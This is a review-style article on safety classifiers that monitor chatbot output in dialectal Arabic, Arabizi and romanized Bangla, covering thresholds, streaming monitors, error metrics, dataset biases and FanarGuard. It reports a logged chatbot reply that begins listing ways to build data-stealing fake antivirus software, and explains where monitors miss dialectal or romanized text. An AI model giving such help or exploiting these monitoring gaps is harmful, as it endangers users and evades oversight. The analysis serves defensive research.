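# Output safety classifiers for dialectal and romanized text in under-resourced languages

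## What an output safety classifier does, and how dialectal and romanized writing differ from standard text

An output safety classifier is a program that reads text from a language model and estimates whether the text is harmful. In a live service, it is part of an output monitor, which takes a set action when the classifier's score exceeds a threshold. The classifier may be a guard model, which is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It may also be an encoder, a much smaller model that turns text into lists of numbers and sorts those into classes.

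Companies run such monitors as one layer among several. OpenAI says it defends against cyber abuse with refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and detection of abuse after the fact. Each layer needs its own test. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives jailbreak results for the model without the production classifiers, so those results don't show how well the classifiers work.

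The classifiers learn from labelled examples, most of which are in a few large languages. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 1.19 million training samples for Qwen3Guard, a widely used family of guard models from Alibaba, and almost half of them are in Chinese or English. Many people write to chatbots in a regional dialect with no official spelling, or type their own language in Latin letters. When a chatbot replies in the same way, its output is unlike most of the text the classifier learned from.

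### One response, from text to action

Suppose a user asks how poisonous a common pesticide is, and the model begins to answer. Software first splits the answer into tokens, the units in which language models process text. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. The classifier takes in these tokens, usually together with the user's question, and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer is harmful. If the estimate is below the threshold, the monitor lets the answer through to the user. If it is above, the monitor blocks the answer, flags it for the record, or escalates it to a person or a stronger classifier.

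The operator picks the threshold, often by deciding how many harmless conversations it is willing to interrupt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on the classifiers Anthropic builds for its Claude models, uses this method. It sets every system to refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges, and then compares how many attacks get through. A threshold that gives the chosen refusal rate on one set of conversations may give a different rate in another language.

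Large services often chain two classifiers. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models, describes the usual arrangement as a lightweight classifier that screens everything and a stronger one that judges only what the first has flagged. This saves a great deal of computation, but the stronger classifier never receives the harmful answers that the first one passes. If the first classifier misses harmful answers in Moroccan Arabic, for example, the whole chain misses them.

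Some guard models return a label instead of a number. Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, unsafe or controversial. "Controversial" is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the service's policy. The operator decides whether to treat it as safe or unsafe, which has much the same effect as moving a threshold.

### Checking the prompt and checking the response

A classifier can also read the user's prompt before the model has written anything. This catches many harmful requests with little compute, but *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives several reasons why it is not enough. A conversation may escalate slowly over many turns, or a role-play may drift. An agent's context may include web pages or documents with hidden instructions that the user didn't write. An innocent question can also get a harmful answer. In the paper's example, the answer to a question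 about pesticide toxicity turns into a synthesis route after several paragraphs. Conversely, a harmful request may get a plain refusal, which is a safe response.

The response therefore needs its own label. The classifier must also consider the prompt, because "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful or harmless depending on what the user asked for. But a classifier trained on both can learn to score the prompt and ignore the response. It could do well this way on the first corpus that Lenin and colleagues assembled, in which 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe responses were harmful from the first token. They tested for this problem with matched pairs, each containing a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. Their first model handled only 13.9 percent of the pairs correctly. A classifier can thus score well on an ordinary test of response classification partly by reading the prompt, and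 this fault is easy to overlook when the prompt and response are in the same language and on the same subject.

A monitor that waits for the finished response has the full context, but chatbots usually show their answers as they write them, so the user may have read the harmful part before the monitor flags it. A streaming monitor instead scores the answer token by token, so that it can be stopped midway. Because a single high score can be a fluke, streaming monitors need a rule for when to act. The monitor in HaloGuard 2.0 acts as soon as one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row each score at least 0.70. If five successive tokens score 0.10, 0.72, 0.40, 0.71 and 0.74, it acts at the fifth. The application then stops the answer, replaces the rest with something safe, or lets it finish and sends it for review.

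A monitor that checks an answer as it streams can make two errors that a check on the finished text cannot. It may stop an answer because the opening looks dangerous, even though the full answer would have been harmless, or it may correctly stop a harmful answer only after the harmful part has appeared on the screen.

### Counting the errors

Researchers evaluate a classifier by comparing its decisions with reference labels, which people gave to the same items. The invented counts below describe a classifier that has processed 1,000 responses, of which people labelled 100 harmful.

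| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful, according to people | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless, according to people | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful responses that the monitor passes, here 20 of 100, or 20 percent. Recall is the share of harmful responses that it catches, the remaining 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64 percent. More than a third of the flags are wrong even with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones nine to one.

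F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either of the two is low. For the harmful class it comes to 0.71. The same calculation for the harmless class gives 0.96, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.84. Researchers prefer it to accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, when one class is rare. A monitor that passed every response in the table would have an accuracy of 90 percent and a macro-F1 of 0.47. (Some papers use "macro F1" for an average over several test sets, as Lenin and colleagues do for their six English benchmarks, so the figure is not always comparable from one paper to the next.)

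Kappa measures agreement between annotators. If the rows of the same table were one annotator's labels and the columns another's, the two would agree on 935 of the 1,000 items. But because both call most items harmless, their expected agreement would be 0.10 × 0.125 + 0.90 × 0.875, or 0.80, even if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (0.935 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80), which is about 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of annotators.

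Zhao and colleagues put the average loss from streaming at around two points of F1 on a scale of 100, but the loss varies by language and model size. On a multilingual test of responses, the smallest streaming version scored 71.4 in Arabic, compared with 75.8 for the whole-response version of the same size, while the two were level in English. In the largest version, the Arabic gap was only about one point. The treatment of "controversial" items matters far more. On a test of toxic Arabic prompts, the largest whole-response version reached an F1 of 88.4 when these items counted as unsafe and 43.5 when they counted as safe. In English, the scores were 92.1 and 74.8, so a setting that seems acceptable in English can perform very poorly in Arabic.

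### Standard Arabic, the dialects and Latin letters

"Arabic" in such a table of results covers several kinds of writing. More than 420 million people speak Arabic natively (Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater, 2024, *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*), and it is an official language of 24 countries. Schools teach Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), and newspapers and governments use it. At home and with friends, people speak a regional variety, such as Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf or Moroccan Arabic. Linguists call this use of separate formal and everyday varieties diglossia. Most Arabic speakers can largely follow MSA, but speakers of two distant dialects may not fully understand each other.

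For most of the history of Arabic, the dialects were mainly spoken. Text messages and social media turned them into written languages too, but no academy or school curriculum standardized the spelling. People write roughly what they hear and borrow from standard spelling when it suits them. The table shows one question, "How is the weather today in Alexandria?", in three forms.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
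| MSA | كيف الطقس اليوم في الإسكندرية؟ |
| Egyptian Arabic in Arabic script | الجو عامل ايه النهارده فى إسكندريه؟ |
| Egyptian Arabic in Arabizi | el gaw 3amel eh ennaharda f eskendreya? |

The Egyptian speaker asks, word for word, what the weather is doing today. The first two lines share only the word for "in" and the name of the city, and even those are spelled differently. The third line has the same words as the second but shares no characters with it, because even the question mark is different in Arabic script.

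The third line is romanized text, which uses Latin letters for a language normally written in another script. Libraries and scholars have formal systems for this, with accents and dots for the sounds that Latin letters lack. Arabizi is an informal way of romanizing Arabic. It began on phones and chat programs that accepted only Latin characters, and many people kept using it after Arabic keyboards arrived. It is best known for using digits in place of missing letters. The 3 in "3amel" stands for ع, a consonant made deep in the throat, because the digit looks like a mirror image of the letter. Similarly, 7 stands for ح, and 2 stands for the catch in the throat in the middle of "uh-oh". Arabizi has no official form, so writers follow their own pronunciation and the European language they know best. Egyptians write g where Lebanese writers use j, and Moroccans, who are used to French, write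 ch for the sound that others spell sh. One word can therefore have many spellings, which is a problem for a classifier that has learned only some of them.

The same habit exists wherever people use Latin keyboards to type a language that has another script. A Bangla speaker may write "তুমি কেমন আছো?" ("how are you?") as "tumi kemon acho?" Romanization and dialect are separate matters. A writer can romanize the standard form of a language, as in the Bangla example, write a dialect in its usual script, or romanize a dialect, as in the Arabizi line above.

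Writers also mix languages, which is called code-mixing. An Egyptian office worker might write "ana fel meeting dilwa2ti" ("I'm in the meeting now"), with an English noun inside an Arabic sentence. Writers mix varieties of Arabic too. Keleg and colleagues cite the linguist As-Said Badawi's classic description of Arabic in Egypt, which has five levels from the most formal to the least. They add that some words belong to both MSA and a dialect, so even the surrounding sentence may not show which one the writer meant.

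Because of this mixing, a yes-or-no label for "dialect" loses information. A trained model can instead give each sentence a level of dialectness (ALDi) score, from 0 for pure MSA to 1 for strongly dialectal writing. Keleg and colleagues scored existing collections of Arabic text and found that the mix varied widely. Of about 32,000 comments deleted from Al Jazeera's website, 63 percent scored below 0.1 and were probably MSA. In a collection of about 15,000 YouTube comments, the figure was 10 percent. Both collections are used to train and test detectors of offensive Arabic, but a detector built on the first would be trained on far less dialect than one built on the second.

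### Three meanings of "under-resourced"

Researchers often call a language "low-resource" or "under-resourced" without saying what it lacks. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) reviews 150 papers that used the terms and finds many criteria, including money, political standing, trained linguists and software. The criteria that matter most for safety classifiers are the number of speakers, the amount of text online, and the number of examples that people have labelled for the task. A shortage of labelled data was the most common criterion, at 39.8 percent, while a shortage of text online accounted for 6.9 percent.

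A language can rank high on one of the three and low on another. Cherokee has around 2,000 speakers and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, has about 50,000, yet Cherokee ranks higher for digital support. Quechua has millions of speakers but still lacks the material for good language software. The remedies also differ, since more online text helps a model learn the language in general but does not teach a classifier which sentences are harmful.

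Egyptian Arabic has tens of millions of speakers and makes up a large part of the Arabic internet, but it may have little safety training data. Alibaba Cloud names eight varieties of Arabic, including Egyptian and Moroccan, in its list of languages that Qwen3Guard supports. The training data, however, has a single entry for Arabic, with 4.71 percent of the samples (about 56,000) and no breakdown by variety. The Qwen team used machine translation to fill gaps in languages other than the original ones. Support for Egyptian Arabic may therefore rest mainly on what the underlying language model learned from general text, and its place on the list is weak evidence that the classifier was trained to recognize harm in Egyptian.

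Public datasets do not fill this gap. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six earlier Arabic safety datasets and found that none offered the same harmful request in several labelled varieties of Arabic. For one of them, AraSafe, volunteers wrote prompts in a range of dialects, but the dataset does not label each prompt's dialect. The six datasets also consist largely of prompts, whereas an output monitor has to learn from responses.

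Romanized Bangla also has many writers but few labelled examples. A guard model that works from a written policy might help with this shortage because it does not need a training set for each language. OpenAI built one, gpt-oss-safeguard, but reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform it.

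## Offensive language, hate speech and harmful assistance are different things to detect

A classifier's training examples also determine what kind of harm it can detect. Researchers who labelled Arabic text mostly took it from social media and marked insults and hatred. Offensive language is insult or obscenity, and hate speech is an attack on people because of a characteristic they share, such as their religion. A chatbot monitor must also catch harmful assistance, which is content that helps someone do damage, such as stealing, deceiving or injuring, and which can be entirely polite.

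### Insults and hatred in Arabic tweets

Working definitions of offensive language and hate speech come from two shared tasks, contests in which teams built classifiers for the same Arabic tweets. They took place in 2020 and 2022 at OSACT, a workshop on Arabic language data and software. For the first contest, *Overview of OSACT4 Arabic Offensive Language Detection Shared Task* (Mubarak, Darwish and colleagues, 2020) defined offensive language as unacceptable or vulgar content, plus any explicit or implicit insult or attack against individuals or groups. It defined hate speech as insults or threats against a group because of its nationality, ethnicity, race, gender, political or sport affiliation, religious belief or another common characteristic. According to the contest's page (OSACT4, 2020), 19 percent of the 10,000 tweets were offensive and 5 percent were hate speech.

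*Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter* (Mubarak, Rashed and colleagues, 2020) includes sport on that list in its labelling guidelines because loyalty to a club, like religion or politics, seldom changes, and because rival fans have often fought. Politics, origin and sport were the three most common grounds for hate speech in the paper's tweets, while religion appeared in only 15 percent of the hate speech. A classifier trained on these tweets therefore learns a good deal about quarrels between fans, which a chatbot company may not count as hate speech.

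For the second contest, Mubarak, Al-Khalifa and Al-Thubaity (2022), in *Overview of OSACT5 Shared Task on Arabic Offensive Language and Hate Speech*, extended offensive language to anything socially unacceptable or impolite. They also allowed hate speech to target an individual, and sorted it into six types: race (with ethnicity and nationality), religion, ideology (with sport), disability, social class and gender. Of 12,698 tweets, 4,463 were offensive, and 1,339 of those were hate speech. The highest macro-F1 was 0.85 for offensive language and 0.83 for hate speech, but only 0.53 for the type of hate speech. Some types were very rare; for example, only three tweets attacked people for a disability.

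In both contests, hate speech was a subset of offensive language. In 2022, the annotators looked for it only in tweets already labeled offensive. If they found nothing rude in a calmly worded argument that some minority should lose its citizenship, they might not check it for hate speech.

### Help with doing damage

Harmful assistance, the third target, needs a different kind of list. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, maintains one such list for testing chatbots. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) divides hazards into twelve categories. Five cover crimes and weapons: violent crime, nonviolent crime, sex crimes, child sexual exploitation, and indiscriminate weapons. The other seven are hate, defamation, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, privacy violations, intellectual property violations, and specialized advice on elections, finance, health or law. The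 twelve fall into three groups: physical hazards, nonphysical hazards (psychological, social or economic damage), and contextual hazards, which depend on the situation.

The list developed from an earlier version of the benchmark. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), the working group found that no existing taxonomy fitted its purpose, so it drew up its own over ten weeks and refined the definitions by writing and reviewing test prompts.

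The twelve MLCommons categories cover more than harmful assistance. Hate, defamation and sexual content concern what a text expresses, as the Arabic definitions do. Most of the others concern what a reader could do with the text, or what could happen to a reader who followed it. The Arabic annotators judged each tweet by itself, whereas an MLCommons evaluator decides whether a response to a given prompt violates the standard.

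### Four hard cases

Suppose someone teases a friend by calling him an "enemy of happiness" and adds a laugh. Under the 2020 guidelines this is clean, because the writer is joking. The instructions for the 2022 data are less clear. In *Emojis as Anchors to Detect Arabic Offensive Language and Hate Speech*, Mubarak, Hassan and Chowdhury (2022) told annotators to look for rude language that people use "to offend a person or a group", including vulgar and swear words. A friendly insult isn't meant to offend, but it may well contain a swear word, and annotators could then reasonably label it either way.

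Quoted insults are also clean under the 2020 guidelines. The examples include "don't say to your friend: You are a pig" and a writer who asks why people insult others by calling them cows. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's explanation of what an ethnic slur means and whom it hurts is not offensive, so it can't be hate speech either. But a classifier that has learned to react to the slur itself will wrongly flag the explanation.

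The 2020 OSACT guidelines list "may God curse you" among the insults, and the 2022 organizers used "May God curse your father for this question!" as an example of offensive language. Neither makes an exception for curses used idiomatically in exasperation, although the 2020 exception for humour might cover some of them. *Let-Mi* (Mulki and Ghanem, 2021), a dataset of replies to women journalists in Lebanon, has a category called "damning" for prayers that God harm a woman. Mulki and Ghanem regard misogyny as a type of hate speech, so a curse that is only offensive under the OSACT definitions can be hate speech in Let-Mi.

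The last case is an exchange about fraud from the logs of Fanar, an Arabic AI platform built by Qatar's national computing institute. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) prints its opening. A user asks, in Gulf dialect, how to make a fake antivirus program that steals people's data. The reply politely says there are several ways to do this and starts to list them. It contains no insult and attacks no group, so an annotator following the OSACT guidelines would call it clean, but under the MLCommons categories it is help with a nonviolent crime.

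| Case | Offensive language? | Hate speech? | Harmful assistance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joking insult to a friend | No in 2020; unclear in 2022 if it contains a swear word | No | No |
| A slur quoted in order to explain or condemn it | No | No | No |
| "May God curse your father", as an idiom | Yes | Not in OSACT; possibly in Let-Mi if sent to a woman | No |
| Courteous instructions for stealing data | No | No | Yes |

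Detecting an insult mainly requires knowledge of the words and how people in a given place use them. "Dog" is an insult in "he is a dog" and harmless in "I have a dog". The Arabic words for lion, falcon and gazelle are usually praise, and Mulki and Ghanem warned their annotators that in Lebanon "oak" can mean a liar. Detecting harmful assistance requires working out what the text would enable somebody to do, so training a classifier on one task gives little reason to expect it to do well on the other.

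The targets also differ in the kind of Arabic they involve. In the 2020 dataset, 71 percent of vulgar tweets were in Egyptian Arabic and none were in MSA, though MSA accounted for 15 percent of all offensive tweets. In the fraud example, the question is in dialect but the answer is in MSA. One exchange can't show how often chatbots answer this way, but if they often do, a monitor that reads only responses has less need to understand dialect when detecting harmful assistance than when detecting insults.

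### From social media to chatbots

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, tested how well classifiers built for one setting work in another. They collected 10,166 messages that people typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, in the spring of 2023. They filtered out the messages that were almost certainly harmless with Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, and labelled the rest by hand. About 7 percent of all 10,166 messages were toxic. The researchers ran four existing tools on the messages and trained a small encoder, RoBERTa, on different collections to compare the results.

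| Classifier | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perspective | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| HateBERT | 6.3 | 77.3 | 11.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9 | 22.4 | 34.6 |
| RoBERTa trained on six earlier datasets combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

Perspective missed 97 percent of toxic messages. HateBERT caught most of them, but about 94 percent of the messages it flagged were harmless. ConvAbuse, which also consists of conversations with chatbots, was the best of the earlier datasets, with an F1 of 51.6. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to how people write. People post their views on social media, but they ask a chatbot questions or give it instructions, and a request that seems friendly may contain the toxic part. About a quarter of the toxic messages were jailbreaks, which try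 to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The encoder trained on the six earlier datasets caught 5 percent of the jailbreaks, compared with 84 percent for the one trained on ToxicChat.

The change of setting was apparently enough to make the tools fail, since a new definition of harm can't explain the whole drop in performance. Apart from an added jailbreak label, the labels in ToxicChat are based on definitions that Marcos Zampieri and colleagues published for English in 2019. The Arabic guidelines of 2020 follow the same work.

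The result is limited evidence about output monitors. More than 99 percent of the messages were in English, the tools date from 2023 or earlier, and the labels describe what users typed, not what the chatbot wrote. The researchers trained one classifier on the chatbot's replies alone, and it reached an F1 of 63.3, but it was still predicting whether the user's message was toxic.

The closest later evidence for Arabic comes from *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026). Its annotators wrote 24,051 chatbot-style prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects, covering seven categories that include fraud and hate speech. Annotators agreed more on fraud (kappa 0.87) and hate speech (0.84) than on harassment (0.72). MARBERTv2, an encoder pretrained on about a billion dialectal tweets, reached a macro-F1 of 0.95 at separating safe from unsafe prompts after training on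 this collection. Four general-purpose language models given only a few examples scored between 0.70 and 0.74.

This fits the ToxicChat result, since tweets seem useful for learning the dialects as long as the labelled examples come from conversations with chatbots. It doesn't repeat that experiment, though, because nobody tested a classifier trained on labelled tweets. The high score also calls for some caution, because a much simpler program that weighs words and letter sequences reached 0.93, which is odd if harmful requests often use neutral words. A likely reason is that the fraud, bullying and hate speech categories, which make up a quarter of all the prompts, contain no safe examples, so a classifier can do well on them by recognizing the topic. The test doesn't measure whether the classifier would also flag someone who asks how to spot a scam.

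### FanarGuard and its two scores

Some answers belong to none of the three targets but still upset many readers. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) give the example of a chatbot that calls frog meat safe to eat and a delicacy, which is harmless by ordinary standards but conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. Their classifier, also called FanarGuard and built at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, reads a prompt with its response in Arabic or English and gives separate scores from 1 to 5 for harmlessness and cultural alignment, meaning conformity with norms widely recognized in Arab societies.

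For harmlessness, the team collected English prompts and responses from public safety datasets and translated them into Arabic with Google Translate rather than a language model, because language models often refuse to translate unsafe text. For culture, it grouped responses in the Fanar chatbot's logs that users had flagged as out of line with Arab norms, and used the groups to list sensitive topics such as inheritance, abortion, apostasy and homosexuality. Language models then wrote 22,264 questions on these topics. Other models answered them under one of two instructions, either to respect Arab and Middle Eastern values or to reflect Western liberal ones. The second instruction was meant to produce misaligned answers. The team also added examples from the safety data that seemed culturally relevant.

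Language models labelled all the training data, without human annotators. A panel drawn from a set of four models scored each pair against written rubrics. The harmlessness score is the average of the panel's ratings, and the cultural score is the lowest rating. Most pairs scored high on both scales, so the team discarded many of these to balance the data. That left 468,000 pairs with harmlessness scores, of which 374,000 were used for training, and 434,000 pairs with cultural scores.

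The classifier is a language model that takes the prompt and response as one text, with a final layer that turns its internal representation into two numbers. Training reduces the squared difference between these numbers and the judges' scores. Predicting a number instead of a yes or no preserves the difference between a slightly tactless answer and a grossly offensive one, and lets an operator set a separate threshold for each score. The team trained three versions, with 0.4, 2 and 4 billion parameters.

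To measure harmlessness, the team used five public English benchmarks and translated them into Arabic. The table gives the average F1 on each version.

| Classifier | Parameters | English | Arabic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| MD-Judge | 7 billion | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 8 billion | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| FanarGuard, smallest | 0.4 billion | 0.83 | 0.81 |
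| FanarGuard, largest | 4 billion | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Two strong English classifiers perform far worse in Arabic than in English, while FanarGuard performs almost as well in Arabic, and its smallest version nearly matches its largest. The Arabic in the table is machine-translated, so the results show only that training on translated Arabic works for translated Arabic. The paper reports no separate results for any dialect or for Arabizi.

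The team built a cultural benchmark of 1,448 question-and-answer pairs, mostly based on questions from Fanar's users. Three people scored each answer from 1 to 5. The largest FanarGuard was off by 0.79 points on average, compared with 0.80 for a human annotator and 0.91 for the language models that had labelled its training data. Fatehkia and colleagues conclude that it agrees with the annotators better than they agree with one another. The comparison favours the classifier, because they measured it against the average of all three people but each person against the average of only two. On intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect consistency, the people scored 0.64 and the classifier 0.54.

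The team also retrained the classifiers without the cultural data to test whether it was necessary. The smallest version's average error on the cultural benchmark rose from 0.97 to 1.39 points, so a classifier evidently does not learn these norms from ordinary safety data.

The 4-billion-parameter version now checks inputs and outputs in Fanar 2.0, the platform's second generation. In Abbas and colleagues' examples, the answer about the fake antivirus program fails on both scores. A recipe for Caribbean rum cake is safe but culturally misaligned, as is the advice that people may keep their distance from parents who disapprove of their way of life.

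### Whose norms?

One reason for a cultural score is that some users complained about these answers without being prompted. Fatehkia and colleagues argue that people forgive a factual slip more easily than an answer that seems to disrespect their values. Omitting the score would not make a chatbot neutral either, because models trained mostly on English text tend to absorb Western assumptions. Scoring culture separately from harmlessness also lets an operator be strict about weapons and lenient about recipes that contain alcohol, or the reverse. The MLCommons benchmark instead applies one policy to all locales, although Ghosh and colleagues accept that later versions will have to address cultural differences.

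The objection is that Arabic speakers do not share a single set of "Arab norms". They include Christians, atheists, feminists and people who live under very different laws. The FanarGuard team states that it looked for sharp contrasts with the West and did not try to model variation within Arab societies. Yet its topics include male guardianship, secularism and leaving Islam, on which Arabs disagree. The scoring rubric also favors one side of these disagreements. An answer that promotes views in conflict with core religious values gets a 1, and one that balances competing values "without clear deference to regional norms" gets a 3. If a Tunisian student asks for the arguments for and against equal inheritance, an even-handed answer could score worse than a conservative one.

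Ignoring the cultural score would not fully solve the problem for an operator who shares this worry. The judges' rubric for harmlessness also included "alignment with Arab culture and Islamic values", and an answer that was highly disrespectful of either could get the lowest score. In the Fanar 2.0 examples, a song in the style of the Quran is labelled unsafe, just like the fake antivirus program. The harmlessness score therefore still includes part of the cultural judgement, whatever threshold the operator sets for the cultural score.

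This is more a reason to leave culture out of the harmlessness rubric than to stop scoring it. It is also a reason to gather better evidence about which norms people share. Three annotators scored the cultural benchmark, two based in Egypt and one in Sudan, all with doctorates. None was based in the Gulf, where Fanar is built, or in the Levant or the Maghreb. Even this small group agreed only moderately. The team examined 17 of the answers on which the annotators differed most and judged that four concerned debatable questions, such as criticism of religion.

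## How much labelled dialectal text exists, how it was collected, and what that does to classifiers

Labelled Arabic is no longer scarce overall. Since 2015, researchers have published dozens of collections of offensive or hateful Arabic, and most are about as large as those in English. Labelled text in particular dialects is still scarce, and so is labelled text from outside social media. A large collection can also mislead a classifier, because abuse is rare and researchers have to search for it. The classifier then learns patterns created by the search along with the signs of abuse.

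### The Arabic record since 2017

*Abusive Language Detection on Arabic Social Media* (Mubarak, Darwish and Magdy, 2017) released two early collections, one of 1,100 tweets in dialect and one of about 32,000 comments that moderators had deleted from Al Jazeera's website. Three Egyptian annotators sorted both into obscene, offensive and clean.

Mulki, Haddad and colleagues (2019) published *L-HSAB*, the first public dataset of hate speech and abuse in Levantine Arabic. They gathered 57,058 tweets, removed those in other dialects by hand, and kept 5,846 after further filtering. Of these, 1,728 were abusive and 468 hateful. The tweets are all Syrian or Lebanese, although Palestinians and Jordanians also speak Levantine Arabic.

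The first OSACT contest followed in 2020. Mubarak and colleagues reported that 33 teams signed up for its hate speech part and 13 submitted results. Publication then sped up. Twelve papers released Arabic datasets in 2021, and 17 more datasets appeared in 2022.

In *Toxic language detection*, Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni (2023) reviewed the 54 Arabic datasets they could find and obtain. More than half draw on Twitter, about ten each on Facebook and YouTube, and one each on Instagram and Reddit. Most contain between 1,000 and 50,000 examples. The reviewers also sorted the datasets by variety of Arabic.

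| Variety | Datasets |
|---|---:|
| Mixed or unspecified | 37 |
| Algerian | 5 |
| Levantine | 3 |
| Gulf, including Saudi | 3 |
| Egyptian | 2 |
| MSA only | 2 |
| Moroccan | 1 |
| Tunisian | 1 |

The "mixed" label in the first row doesn't guarantee that any particular dialect is present, because Bensalem and colleagues applied it to any dataset that wasn't entirely in MSA and whose creators hadn't aimed at one dialect. Only six of the 54 datasets label the language, dialect or script of each text. For most of the others, measuring how well a classifier does on Iraqi or Moroccan Arabic would require labelling the texts again.

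No dataset in the review is devoted to Iraqi, Sudanese, Yemeni or Libyan Arabic. Even Egyptian has only two: the 1,100 tweets from 2017 and a set of 3,570 artificial sentences for testing hate speech detectors. The mixed collections contain much more Egyptian, but in most of them it isn't labelled.

Arabizi appears in only eight datasets, most of them Algerian, because researchers usually discard Latin letters. When Mulki and Ghanem built their dataset of replies to women journalists, for instance, they dropped tweets that mixed Arabic script with Arabizi.

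The review also found few examples of subtle abuse and no dataset that grades how severe the abuse is. Only one dataset was made to test what language models write, a set of unfinished sentences about social groups for AraBERT to complete. Eight datasets contain post IDs instead of text, to comply with platform rules. Anyone using them has to download the posts again, and abusive posts are the most likely to have disappeared.

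Some of these gaps have since narrowed. *Arabic hate speech detection using deep learning*, a survey of work from 2020 to 2024, lists a collection of more than 24,000 Saudi tweets and another of 403,688 tweets meant to cover Jordanian Arabic. The Jordanian set is far larger than almost all earlier sets, but its four labels run from "extremely positive" to "negative", so it is hard to combine with the others.

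The largest recent contest, MAHED in 2025, had three datasets with more than 22,000 items in total, including memes (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2025, *MAHED Shared Task*). In one part, teams had to classify texts as hate, hope or neither. Its dataset had 9,843 texts, of which 1,849 were hateful.

Alam, Rahman and colleagues (*CUET_Zahra_Duo@Mahed 2025*, 2025) came eighth in that part with a macro-F1 of 0.698. Their classifier, a large version of AraBERT, missed 94 of the 287 hateful test texts (33 percent) and wrongly flagged about 7 percent of the others. They noticed dialect words in two of the errors they examined, although they also blamed sarcasm for one of them. The team's cleaning step converted informal text to standard Arabic, which may have made dialect harder to handle. It also deleted Latin letters and numbers, so a message entirely in Arabizi would have reached the classifier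 blank.

Contest organizers have begun to include chatbots. In *Second Call for Participation*, Alam (2026) invited teams to ArGuard 2026, a contest that covers harmful memes and prompts to language models, but not the models' responses.

### Searching for rare abuse

Only about 1 to 2 percent of Arabic tweets are offensive. A random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain about 100 to 200 offensive ones, which is too few to train a good classifier. Researchers therefore search for tweets that are more likely to be abusive, but each search method misses some abuse.

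The simplest way to collect offensive text is to search for slurs. Mubarak, Darwish and Magdy built a list of obscene words and hashtags from phrases common in rude messages. A search with such a list finds only the insults its compilers thought of, in the spellings they expected, so it misses contempt in polite words and slurs from dialects they don't know. The list was also a weak detector by itself. *Offensive Language Detection in Under-resourced Algerian Dialectal Arabic Language* (Boucherit and Abainia, 2022) reports an F1 of around 60 out of 100.

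The OSACT organizers collected tweets without using slur lists. For 2020 they searched for tweets that repeat *ya*, a particle that Arabic speakers use to address someone, as in "ya kalb" ("you dog"). For 2022 they searched for emojis that often accompany insults. Neither cue depends on a topic or a dialect, but the *ya* search favours abuse addressed to someone over abuse about someone else, and the emoji search misses insults without emojis.

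Researchers who collect deleted comments don't have to search for abuse, because moderators have already found it. But the dataset reflects the website's rules and its moderators' skills, and abuse that they overlooked or couldn't understand is missing. In the Al Jazeera collection, even the comments labelled "clean" were deleted by moderators, so a classifier trained only on this collection gets no examples of the ordinary comments that they left up.

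Some researchers collect text from people they already consider abusive. Bensalem and colleagues describe a 2018 dataset whose creators used keywords, photos and user names to classify Twitter users as jihadist or safe, then labelled every tweet from the jihadist users as hate. This produces many labels quickly, but even such a user's tweet about the weather counts as hate speech. A classifier trained on these labels may learn to recognize the users and their usual subjects.

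Searching by target has a similar drawback. Mulki and Ghanem collected replies to seven Lebanese journalists who covered the protests of October 2019, but 4,677 of the 6,603 replies, or 71 percent, were to one woman. Her name was the most frequent word in the tweets that threatened violence. A classifier trained on these tweets could learn to treat her name as a sign of a threat.

To build L-HSAB, Mulki and colleagues searched for the names of groups that often attract abuse, such as refugees, women, Arabs and Druze, and collected tweets from the timelines of politicians, activists and television presenters. They then gave words positive scores if they were more common in hateful tweets and negative scores if they were more common in normal ones.

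| Word | Score |
|---|---:|
| dogs | 5.85 |
| Syrian | 2.15 |
| Arabs | 1.39 |
| thanks | −1.58 |
| minister | −2.30 |

A classifier that relies on words like "dogs", a common insult, and "Syrian", a nationality, may flag a harmless sentence about a Syrian baker. It may also pass an insult to a minister because polite messages to ministers were common in its training data.

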